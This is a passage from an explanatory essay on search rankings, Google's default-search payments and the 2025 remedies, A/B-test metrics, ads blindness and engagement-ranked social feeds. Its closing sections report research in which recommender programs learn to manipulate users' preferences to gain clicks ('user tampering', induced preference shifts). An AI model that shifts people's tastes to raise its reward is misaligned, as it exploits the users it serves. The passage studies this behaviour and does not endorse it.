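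The hospital was also at fault. Health officials found that it had improperly handed the running of the department to outside partners and had published misleading information. The family might have found the same hospital through a directory or a television advertisement, but the auction favored whoever could earn the most from a patient, and a clinic can earn a great deal from a desperate family whether or not the treatment works. The predicted click-through rate doesn't correct for this, since people with few other options are likely to click on a promised cure.

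Baidu openly sold the listing to the hospital, so the Wei case doesn't show that payment was part of the formula for organic results, though people sometimes cite it as proof that payment corrupts search rankings. The difference would have meant very little to Wei's family, who could not easily tell paid results from organic ones.

### How revenue buys more searches

Google also uses its advertising revenue to attract more searches, by paying partners to make it the default search engine. It usually pays each partner a share of the advertising revenue from the searches that partner sends. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that these payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021, nearly four times all of Google's other search costs combined.

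Apple received most of the money, an estimated $20 billion in 2022. The default in its Safari browser accounts for 28% of general search queries in the United States. Altogether, half of US queries come through defaults that the contracts cover, and another 20% come through copies of Google's Chrome that users downloaded themselves.

Revenue sharing makes it hard for a rival to win these places. Suppose Google earns $50 from a thousand searches in a browser and gives the developer 40%, or $20. A smaller search engine with fewer advertisers might earn only $25 from the same searches, so it would have to give the developer 80% to match Google's offer. If a fifth of the users then went back to Google, the smaller engine would earn only $20 and have to give the developer all of it. The price increases described above strengthen Google's position, because the more it earns from each search, the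 more it can share.

The payments can also discourage a partner from becoming a competitor. Apple has built parts of a search engine, including its own index. An internal assessment in 2018 estimated that launching a full search engine would cost Apple more than $12 billion in revenue over the first five years, even if it kept 80% of the queries. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive who founded the search engine Neeva, testified that the payments "basically freeze the ecosystem in place".

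Google uses its income from queries to pay for defaults, which bring more queries and so more income. Google argued that people would choose it anyway. When Firefox changed its default to Yahoo in 2014, most users switched back to Google. Google is also the most popular search engine on Windows, where Microsoft's Edge browser uses Bing by default. The court replied that defaults are weaker when the alternative is a famous, high-quality product, and that among people who stay with Edge, 80% of searches go to Bing. Some of those people may like Microsoft's products. How much a default helps probably depends on which search engine has it. A little-known search engine would gain fewer users from it than Google does, and would keep fewer of those it gained.

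### What the court changed

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on remedies in September 2025. Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts for its search engine, its browser or its AI assistants, and it may not make a share of revenue depend on keeping them in place for more than a year. It must give qualified competitors some data from its index, as well as the user data described earlier. It must also offer them syndication, which lets them license Google's search results and text advertisements to show to their own users. The judgment lasts six years.

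The court also required Google to disclose material changes to its advertising auctions, so that it can no longer raise prices by secretly adjusting the auctions and hiding the increases within normal price movements. The requirement doesn't limit prices, however, and an advertiser who learns of an increase still has few other places to buy the same kind of click.

The government had asked for much more. The court refused to make Google sell Chrome, or to provide for a possible sale of the Android operating system later, because Google had not used either to impose the illegal restraints. It didn't require Google to share its advertising data, to show users a menu of search engines, or to let advertisers limit their bids to exact matches for their keywords. It also declined to prohibit Google from favouring its own services, because it found no legal or factual basis for such a rule in this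 case.

For the revenue loop, the most important remedy the court refused was a ban on Google paying for defaults. The court thought a ban would badly hurt, and in some cases cripple, the companies that depend on the money. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, argues that the limits on contracts are unlikely to achieve much, since the court itself accepted that nobody else could outbid Google. He puts more hope in syndication and data sharing, if the prices are reasonable and the data are fresh. But a competitor may use Google's results for at most 40% of its queries in the first year, and that share is meant to fall over the five-year licence, so the competitor has to build its own system in the meantime.

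Putting the remedies into practice has been slow. According to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), they took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google had not yet had to share any data. A technical committee that advises on enforcement still had to settle the licence terms and privacy safeguards, and there were no criteria for who counted as a competitor. PhoneArena's *Google fights back against monopoly ruling in new appeal* reports that Google had also asked to suspend the data sharing during its appeal, arguing that sharing would endanger users' privacy and discourage rivals from building their own technology.

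Google wants the appeals court to exclude companies that make chatbots from receiving the data, because generative AI products did not exist in the period the case covered. In November 2026 the technical committee told the judge that Google could supply these companies with syndicated results while blocking "grounding", the use of retrieved pages as a basis for a language model's answers (Koenig 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). In a separate argument over compliance, Google accused the government of demanding measures beyond the court's order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

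Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn both the finding that it broke the law and the remedies, and says there is no evidence that its partners would have chosen a rival without the contracts. It made its last written argument in October (Koenig (2026), *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). The government wants the court to uphold the finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost (2026), *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*). The states warn that Google would otherwise be free to buy future defaults with the proceeds of its past conduct (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The court has scheduled oral arguments for January 2027 (Perlman (2026), *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). If the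 states win, Google will have to attract searches without paying for defaults, which would be a much better test of how many users choose it for its results.

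## What do the system's metrics tell the people who run it?

The engineers and managers who run a search engine decide which ranking changes to release, usually after looking at metrics from an experiment. This makes them part of the feedback loop. If they keep only the changes that raise a metric, the ranking moves towards whatever raises it, even if no model is trained on that metric.

### How search engines release a ranking change

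Suppose an engineer wants to rank vacuum cleaner reviews that include original tests above reviews that repeat the manufacturer's claims. Human raters can first compare the old and new results. If they prefer the new ones, the engineer runs an A/B test. The search engine randomly assigns some users to the new ranking (the treatment) and others to the existing one (the control), and keeps each user in the same group throughout. Any difference in how the two groups behave is then due to the ranking or to chance.

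The engineer also needs a decision metric, the number used to decide whether to release the change. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a paper by Microsoft staff, calls it the overall evaluation criterion. Suppose the metric is visits per user, which averages 10 a month with a standard deviation of 10. Even with a million users in each group, the two averages could differ by 0.028 visits through luck, so the test can't reliably detect a change smaller than about 0.3%. In a launch review, managers look at the decision metric alongside others, such as speed and revenue, and approve the change, reject it or ask for more tests.

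Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. They also cite a count of about 12,000 randomised experiments at Google in 2009, about 10% of which led to business changes. Some of the successes were probably luck. At the usual 95% confidence level, testing 12,000 changes that had no effect would produce about 600 significant results, half of them apparent improvements.

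A metric can also rise because the company has started recording it differently. In one Microsoft experiment, engineers added code that ran whenever a user clicked a result. The code slowed the page slightly, yet users seemed to click more. Browsers lose some click reports when the user moves on to the next page too quickly, so the delay probably gave more reports time to be sent.

### Why worse results looked better at Bing

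The two main long-term goals of Bing's executives were a larger share of all search queries and more revenue per search. When a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor results, those users made over 10% more queries on average and brought in over 30% more revenue.

People who didn't find what they wanted searched again and clicked more advertisements. If the organic results for our cat owner's query are all about car vacuum cleaners, an advertisement for a cordless model that picks up pet hair may be the best link on the page. Revenue rose by 30% and queries by 10%, so revenue per query rose by about 18% (1.30/1.10), and the extra searches explain only part of the gain.

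To find a better decision metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The table applies the formula to a group of 1,000 users, with invented numbers.

| Version of the search engine | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per month |
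|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ranking | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Bug, at first | 10 | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| Bug, after users lose patience | 8.5 | 2.2 | 18,700 |
| Better ranking | 10.5 | 1.8 | 18,900 |

If Bing judged a short test by the number of queries, it would release the bug and reject the better ranking. The better ranking saves people so much searching that total queries fall by 5.5%, even though people visit more often. Bing would release the better ranking if it judged the test by sessions per user, and would reject the bug once people started to visit less.

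The other two parts of the formula, the number of users and queries per session, make poor decision metrics. The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show which version attracts more people. Queries per session can fall because people found the answer sooner or because they gave up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion, reasoning that satisfied people return. It still wanted more revenue, but not if that meant fewer sessions.

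Bad results could also raise sessions per user in the short term. If the cat owner fails to find a vacuum cleaner in the morning and tries again after lunch, her searches count as two sessions, while those of someone who succeeds the first time count as one.

### Seven weeks of worse results

Microsoft researchers tested this on purpose. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day experiment in early 2011 on 2.2 million American users of an unnamed search engine, almost certainly Bing. Half the users got the normal ranking. The other half got an older one, built with a simpler model, that scored about three points lower on NDCG, the ranking metric described earlier. Someone in this second group who searched for "yahoo email" saw Yahoo's home page first, then an eHow article and a Wikipedia page. The top ten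 results differed between the two rankings for nearly every query, though many queries kept the same top three.

Users worked harder from the first day. They typed over 2% more queries per session, and fewer of their searches ended with a click on a page where they stayed more than 30 seconds. But sessions per user rose for the first three days, then fell gradually, and the loss took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. The early rise was small enough to be chance, but a team that stopped the test after three days would have had no warning from this metric.

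Over the whole experiment, users with the worse ranking were active on 0.3% fewer days but were no more likely to stop using the search engine altogether. This average includes many people who rarely saw a bad result, so Song and colleagues also looked at about 10,000 users who first typed one of some 450 badly affected queries after the third week. Those with the worse ranking then had about 5% fewer sessions than the comparison group in the first few days, and up to 20% fewer on the worst day. They typed more queries for about a week as they tried to get better results, then fewer.

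The share of their searches that were navigational queries, such as "facebook", also rose from about 40% to as much as 64%. They seem to have kept using the search engine for easy tasks and taken harder ones elsewhere, or dropped them. Their click-through rate fell at first and then recovered, because people nearly always click something after a navigational query. An engineer looking only at that rate would have concluded that the problem had gone away.

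The figures for the affected users are less reliable than those for the full groups. The researchers chose these users by what they searched for after the ranking had changed, and the ranking may have influenced who made those searches. But the comparison of the full groups, which is reliable because users were assigned at random, also shows fewer active days.

### What did one point of quality cost Google?

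Google's 2020 test, described earlier, lasted about twice as long. Search quality fell by one IS point, about twice the loss from removing Wikipedia from the results, and global search revenue fell by 0.66% to 0.99%.

The court described the study's result in two ways. In its findings of fact, it said that a significant loss of quality "would not result in a significant loss of revenues". In its legal analysis, it said that the study showed Google "would not lose search revenue" at all. The second statement is wrong on the court's own figures, but the court's conclusion about monopoly power doesn't depend on that statement.

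Ryan Moulton, a Google ranking engineer who says he set up the experiments, objected publicly in 2025, speaking for himself in posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable. He called the figures big rather than small, and said that people attempt fewer tasks when results get worse. He also argued that quality and usage are both so noisy that comparing them understates how much quality matters. This is a good objection to a trend drawn through many small launches, where errors in measuring quality flatten the line, but it is weaker against a single deliberate loss of a full point. Moulton added that, as far as he knew, nobody had tested removing Wikipedia, and that the Wikipedia comparison was meant to give an intuitive feel for the raters' scale.

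Bing's revenue rose when its results were very poor, while Google's fell. The two search engines and their faults differed, but the contrast may also be partly due to the effect on revenue changing over time. As an invented example, suppose worse results raise revenue by 2% in the first month, then lower it by 1% in the second and by 3.5% in the third. The average over the three months is a loss of 0.8%, which is within Google's range, but the third month's loss is more than four times as large. The court gave only the overall range, which would fit a steady loss equally well.

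Pandu Nayak warned that larger drops in quality might take Google past points where it would suddenly lose much more traffic. A rough calculation supports him. Bing scored about 3.9 points below Google in the comparison described earlier. If the scales match and each point lost reduces revenue by the same amount, Google could fall to Bing's level and lose only about 3% to 4% of its revenue. Users would have to be remarkably loyal for the loss to be that small, even with Google's default contracts. But Nayak had no measurement of where such points might be.

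### How Google's users learned to ignore advertisements

Ads can also look more profitable in a short test than they are. Showing more ads on a page brings more clicks at first, but people who keep seeing bad ones gradually stop looking at ads. Google calls this ads blindness, and the β term in its auction formula is meant to account for it. Good ads make people more likely to look at ads, an effect called sightedness.

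*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google's search advertising group measured this learning. Running an A/B test for longer is not enough, because the learning is small compared with the immediate effect of showing more advertisements, and that effect varies with the season and with other changes to the system.

To measure whether seeing more advertisements changes how often people click on them, Google ended the experimental treatment and kept recording clicks. Suppose group A sees the usual number of advertisements for three months while group B sees twice as many. Google then shows both groups the usual number. Both groups now see the same pages, so if group A clicks 5.0% of the advertisements and group B clicks 4.8%, group B has learned to click 4% less often.

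An A/A test compares two groups that see the same thing. Engineers normally use one to check their equipment, since a difference between the groups suggests something is wrong. Hohnhold and colleagues used that difference as their measurement.

They also found a way to follow the learning as it happened. Each day, Google showed group B's pages to a fresh random sample of users who had nearly always seen the normal ones. Comparing this sample with group B separated the effect of long exposure from that of the day's advertisements. Across ten changes to the advertising system, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level roughly along the curve

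change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−rt)),

with the same learning rate r for all ten. If half of the learning took 30 days, a one-week test would catch only 15% of the final change, while a 90-day test would catch 88%.

Whether people became more or less likely to click on advertisements depended on the quality of the ones they had seen or clicked before. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, measured quality by how relevant an advertisement was and how good the page it linked to was. Google used the results to change its auction in 2011. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which the researchers say was good for users and the business.

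A cut like this can pay for itself. If the removed half supplied a quarter of the clicks, and each click earned the same amount, Google would break even once people became a third more likely to click the remaining advertisements.

In slides that became public through the antitrust trial, Google (2023) called user learning "a user-centric quality metric". It does partly measure quality, since people who keep clicking advertisements have probably not had many bad experiences with them. But people may also click more because advertisements have become harder to tell from organic results, and Hohnhold and colleagues found that changes to the page's design were much harder to model than changes in quality. The method measures whether people still click, and the number of advertisements that earns the most in the long run may be more than users would choose.

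Long experiments are also harder to run because the search engine can lose track of users. In a 78-day experiment for Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025), anyone who logged out or reset their browser's cookie counted as a new user. Google repeated the analysis using only users whose records predated the experiment, to check whether including the newer users was hiding an effect.

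### The 2019 dispute over queries

By 2015, Google's advertising group had published evidence against chasing short-term revenue. Four years later, several executives had to decide how to respond to a revenue shortfall.

In early 2019 Google declared a seven-week "Code Yellow" because search revenue might miss its first-quarter target. Gizmodo reported that Ben Gomes, then the head of search, told colleagues it was good to aim for more queries and more users, but that they were becoming "too involved with ads for the good of the product and company". He also objected to using the total number of queries, a metric that had risen during Bing's bug. The U.S. Department of Justice's exhibit list dates an email from Gomes about the episode to 23 March.

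The shortage continued into the second quarter. In emails from 30 April to 3 May, released as *Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2019), executives discussed how to get more searches from Chrome, Google's browser. Jerry Dischler wrote for the advertising team and Anil Sabharwal for Chrome. One option was to undo a change made to Chrome's address bar seven months earlier that had reduced the number of searches.

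Sabharwal argued against undoing the change. He wrote that everyone agreed this would be worse for users, and that some people in a test without the change had complained on Reddit about what they took to be a bug. He suggested other ways to raise the number of queries, such as adding new search suggestions and placing search higher in the address bar's list. Nick Fox, another executive, agreed that the new address bar was better but doubted that it mattered much to people's overall experience of Chrome. He pointed out that the sums of money were large.

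On 3 May Dischler asked them to move faster. He wrote that if the company missed its plan, the sales team would miss its quota for a second quarter in a row and the share price would suffer. He asked whether they should reconsider undoing the change, or find quick adjustments that would bring in more queries. He added that the search team was already helping to speed up a new mobile layout that would be "very revenue positive". He said he had not pushed harder because he didn't want people to hear that "we're doing this thing because the Ads team needs revenue".

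The emails stop before a decision on the address bar, but they show how a launch review under pressure can start to delay features that save people searches. All the teams, including advertising, had approved the new address bar in 2018, knowing roughly how many queries it would lose. In April 2019, Sabharwal wrote that, knowing what they now knew, they would probably have held it back until they could balance it with launches that added queries.

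They don't show anyone changing the order of organic results to earn money. The "search ranking" experiments Sabharwal describes concern where search suggestions appear in Chrome's address bar. Sabharwal also had a commercial argument on his side, since Google would lose all the searches of people who gave up on Chrome.

Google's defence in court was more general. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve* quotes a filing in which the company says it sets annual goals for raising search quality, as measured by the IS score. Such a goal protects against Bing's mistake, because raters don't score a page higher when users have to search twice. But it doesn't address Gomes's worry about how much attention the people responsible for search were giving to revenue.

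Moulton says that a strict firewall separates search from advertising, and that he never learned how his own experiments affected advertising revenue. This is evidence that ranking engineers don't tune results to sell advertisements. His account is also consistent with the emails, because the pressure in 2019 reached executives, who can choose which projects to speed up without showing engineers any revenue figures.

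### When revenue corrects poor quality, and when it hides it

In the *Dischler Testimony* (2023), Dischler agreed that dissatisfied users won't come back to Google. If that is right, a search engine that lets its results get worse will eventually lose money, and its managers will have a reason to fix the results. How soon they notice the problem depends on how much money the bad results bring in in the meantime.

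Bing's bug raised revenue per user by 30%. If each session kept earning the higher amount, users would have to cut their sessions by 23% to cancel that gain. On the worst day in Song and colleagues' experiment, the most affected users had 20% fewer sessions. With that drop, Bing's revenue would still be 4% higher than before the bug. This is not a forecast, because the figures come from different experiments with different bad results. But it shows that revenue can still be up after users have started to leave, and that a longer test won't necessarily reveal the problem to someone who looks only at revenue.

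Revenue is a better guide to the quality of search results when people can easily switch to another search engine, because dissatisfied users then leave sooner and in larger numbers. It is a worse guide when the company's search engine is the default on most browsers and devices, or in the last weeks of a quarter when the sales team is short of its target.

Small losses of quality are a separate problem because they are hard to detect in revenue. At the rate in Google's test, a tenth of an IS point would be worth about $100 million to $145 million a year on its 2021 search advertising revenue. That is less than 0.1% of the total, and an ordinary A/B test could easily miss it. Kohavi and colleagues found that running a test for longer didn't make the estimates more precise for several of Bing's key metrics. A company that relied on revenue to detect each small loss could approve dozens of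 them, which is a good reason for Google to judge changes by raters' scores as well.

All of these corrections start with a user noticing that something is wrong. If the cat owner never learns that a cheaper vacuum cleaner would have worked better, her search counts as a success on every measure of her behaviour.

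## Does optimising for engagement serve what people want, or change it?

Engagement is user activity that a company can log, such as clicks, replies, shares, time spent and return visits. A ranking built to increase it can fail people in two ways. They may engage with things they don't value, and the ranking then shows them more of what they would rather not see. Or the ranking may change what they want, shifting their tastes towards ones that make them engage more. A better measure of what people want could solve the first problem but not the second, because people would sincerely report the wishes that the ranking had given them.

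Most of the evidence comes from social media feeds, in which a platform chooses posts for users who haven't typed a query.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets Twitter's ranking chose with the tweets users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets from their usual timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

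The ranked tweets scored slightly higher on this question, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely individual answers vary. But the ranked political tweets scored 0.18 SD lower than the political tweets in the chronological list. Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline, so a team that looked only at time would have missed the lower score for political tweets.

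The ranked tweets also expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random ranked tweet would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time overall and 70% of the time among political tweets. The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, and people felt worse about the other side after reading them. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier with the ranked timeline, because platforms test their rankings partly on whether users come back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

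The researchers then ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. This list was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Giving people what they say they want could therefore show them fewer opposing views. The researchers could avoid this by choosing the less hostile of two tweets whenever a reader had rated them equally. A platform can also choose from far more than twenty tweets, and might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

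This is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ, but it doesn't show that the stated preference is the right one to follow. Someone may say she doesn't want celebrity gossip because she would like to be less interested in it, and still enjoy reading it. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's users in general, and rating twenty tweets one at a time is quite different from scrolling through a feed.

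### Facebook's attempt at a better metric

Facebook had already tried to rank posts by something closer to what people value. In January 2018 it announced that its feed would favour posts likely to start "meaningful social interactions", mainly conversations between friends and relatives, over videos and news that people watched or read passively. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

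In 2021 the Wall Street Journal described how the change worked, using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. A like was worth 1 point, a reshare without comment was worth 5, and a substantial comment was worth 30, with adjustments for how close the people were. Without those adjustments, a photo of a kitten with 200 likes and two substantial comments would score 260. An accusation against a local politician with 20 likes and 15 substantial comments would score 470, even if all 15 came from people insulting each other.

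Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now did better on the platform. The warnings were based on internal analysis and complaints, not an experiment that isolated the effect on readers, so we can't tell from them how much angrier readers became. But Facebook's scoring shows why a metric with a more attractive name may not solve the problem, since it counted a comment whether or not its writer was glad to have had the exchange.

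### Turning the ranking off

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when people stop using a ranked feed. They worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US presidential election, and randomly gave some participants a feed with the newest posts first. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public policy school where Guess teaches, the study covered 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December.

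These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But the researchers found no significant effect on how people felt about the two parties, how far apart they were on the issues, or how much they knew about politics.

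A related experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Scimex, a science news site, reports that this cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and reduced people's knowledge of the news, again with no significant effect on polarization.

These results are evidence against the idea that a few months of engagement ranking polarises an individual much. They are weaker evidence about what years of it did to everyone, because the participants had used ranked feeds long before the experiment and the people whose posts they saw had learned what ranked well. The participants were also heavy users. Those who kept Facebook's normal ranking spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average American user.

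### Changing what the ranking promotes

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Later experiments moved particular kinds of post instead. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or hostility to the other party. Posts that expressed at least four of them made up about 11% of the average feed. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal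 feeds.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but not in the survey after the experiment. Three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so probably few of them were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

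The 2024 version of the paper reported no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version later published in *Science*, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. If so, a company that judged the change by engagement would have a reason to reject it.

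Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This result was exploratory and needs confirming. If it holds, an engagement ranking could spread hostility just by promoting political posts, without favouring the hostile ones.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. A browser extension applied the alternatives to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The first moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up, and the second also moved insults and outrage down. The third added posts that contradicted political stereotypes. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans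 and Democrats to value, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

Together, the five alternatives reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees, and lowered the researchers' broader index of polarization by 0.027 SD. Most of the ten outcomes chosen in advance, including well-being, news knowledge and support for partisan violence, showed no significant change. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. The polarization result is more credible than this calculation alone suggests, because all five estimates were in the same direction and the earlier experiment on X had found something similar. But only 3,739 people answered the final survey, and the extension could not change what anyone saw on a phone.

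Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X, even though platforms supposedly tune their feeds to hold people's attention. Stray and colleagues take the increase as a sign that a platform may be able to reduce polarization without losing business. However, people reported slightly worse experiences, mostly those who saw added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. A feed can be better for politics but less pleasant to read, and neither measuring engagement nor asking people what they prefer can settle which matters more.

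The experiments with altered feeds show that what a ranking promotes can change political feelings, at least a little, but they don't show what the platforms' own rankings do. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking in the summer of 2023. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. About a quarter had used the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the ranking on separately from the effect of turning it off. The table gives the changes in percentage points, relative to people who kept their existing feed.

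| Outcome | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. The researchers found that the ranking promoted conservative content and led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after the ranking was turned off. This could explain why removing a ranking has so little effect. But the people who started on the chronological feed were a minority and may have been easier to influence for some other reason.

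This asymmetry doesn't explain what the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found about polarization, because Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on polarization in either direction. They did find changes in opinions about particular policies and events, which people may hold less firmly than their feelings about a party.

### Would a ranking learn to change its users?

The experiment on X suggests that an engagement ranking can change people's opinions, but it doesn't show that the ranking promoted conservative content because conservative users engage more. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a program trained to maximise clicks could learn to change people as well as find items they already like, because it can get more clicks when their choices are easier to predict. He suggested that people with extreme political views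 are more predictable, so a program with no concept of politics might still push its users towards the extremes.

Making people more predictable benefits the program only if they also click more. Someone who never clicks anything is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to the platform. The program can learn to change people in this way only if its training rewards it for their later clicks.

Whether it gets that credit depends on what its designers reward. Let r_t be 1 if the user clicks at step t and 0 if she doesn't. A next-click learner picks the item with the highest expected r_t. A long-run learner picks items to maximise the expected value of

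r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later clicks count. Methods for learning from rewards that arrive over many steps belong to reinforcement learning.

Suppose a user clicks 50% of the cooking videos she is shown and 40% of the angry political ones, but after the first political video she clicks 70% of them. Real tastes change more slowly, but the arithmetic is the same if the change takes months. A system that maximises the next click shows her cooking, because 50% is more than 40%, and gets an average of 5 clicks over ten videos. Showing her only politics gets 0.4 + 9 × 0.7, or 6.7. If the videos continue indefinitely, a system that maximises long-run clicks does better by changing her taste whenever its discount factor, γ, is above one-third.

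Training on the next click removes the incentive to change her taste, but it may change anyway. If she had clicked 55% of political videos at the start, the next-click learner would have shown her one immediately, and her taste would have shifted too. Performative prediction, in which a prediction alters what it predicts, covers such changes whether or not the system is trained to produce them. A next-click learner changes people only when showing them what they already click happens to change them, while a long-run learner can give up clicks now to produce the change.

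### What the simulations found

The research on programs that learn to shift people's tastes relies on simulated users. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this behaviour "user tampering". They diagrammed cause and effect in a recommender system and showed that the program's recommendations can affect its later rewards by changing the user's preferences. They then used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, to train a program to recommend media to simulated users. It learned to polarise them with its early recommendations and then to recommend media that suited their polarised preferences.

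The simulated users changed in this way because the researchers wrote rules that made them change. The experiment shows that an ordinary learning method can find and use a way to shift users' preferences when one exists. It can't show how easily real people's preferences shift, or whether a program could learn to shift them from noisy data on millions of people.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues trained a model to predict, before a recommender goes live, how it would shift users' preferences. They then penalised recommenders for unwanted shifts. In simulation, the penalty kept preferences closer to what the researchers defined as safe, whether the recommender was trained to win the next click or to maximise engagement over the long run. The method learns from records of behaviour how preferences change, so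 it might eventually work on real data. But it has to assume how preferences lead to choices, and nobody can observe people's true preferences to check its estimates.

Limiting how a ranking system changes users' preferences also requires a definition of a safe shift. Carroll and colleagues compared users' preferences with the ones they started with, and with the ones they would have developed under random recommendations. If a beginner who watches cooking videos comes to enjoy harder recipes, the first comparison counts that as a deviation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both the speed and the total size of the change, relative to what would have happened under some reference system. For example, a platform might limit the shift in a user's share of political viewing to two percentage points a month and ten in total. Somebody would still have to choose the reference system.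 A chronological feed on X would not be neutral, since it would include accounts that the ranked feed had led people to follow.

### How operators could bring the incentive back

Training a ranking system only on the next click may not prevent it from learning to change what people want. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why. In its simplest test, a program repeatedly chooses between an action that gives more reward now and one that gives less now but improves its situation at the next step. A program trained only on the current step should always choose the larger immediate reward. The researchers then added meta-learning, a second process that adjusts how the first one learns. It ran several copies of the program for a while and replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Some programs learned to give up immediate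 reward, because copies that did so scored better over the period of the comparison. In a toy model of content recommendation, strong meta-learners also gained by changing their simulated users.

Engineers who compare ranking models and keep the best can have the same effect as this second process. Suppose a team trains twenty next-click models with slightly different settings, gives each one 50,000 users for three months, and releases the model whose users visit most often in the last month. One model happens to show more stories that end on a cliffhanger, and its users get into the habit of checking for the next part. The team rewards that habit when it picks this model, although the model's training never did. If the team does this every quarter and each release adds 1% to visits in this way, visits will be 13% higher after three years. The team might believe throughout that it was finding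 out what people like.

A model can be rewarded for changing its users only if it gets credit for the users it has changed. An A/B test gives it that credit by keeping each user in the same group. In simulations, Krueger and colleagues removed the credit by moving programs between environments, so that none kept the situation it had created. Programs that had failed the researchers' test then passed. A company could do something similar by reassigning users at random every day, but it would lose the long-run information that protects users from bad results. In Microsoft's test of a worse ranking, daily reassignment would have spread the slow fall in sessions across both rankings. A long-run metric can detect harm that users notice slowly, but for the same reason it can reward a change in the users.

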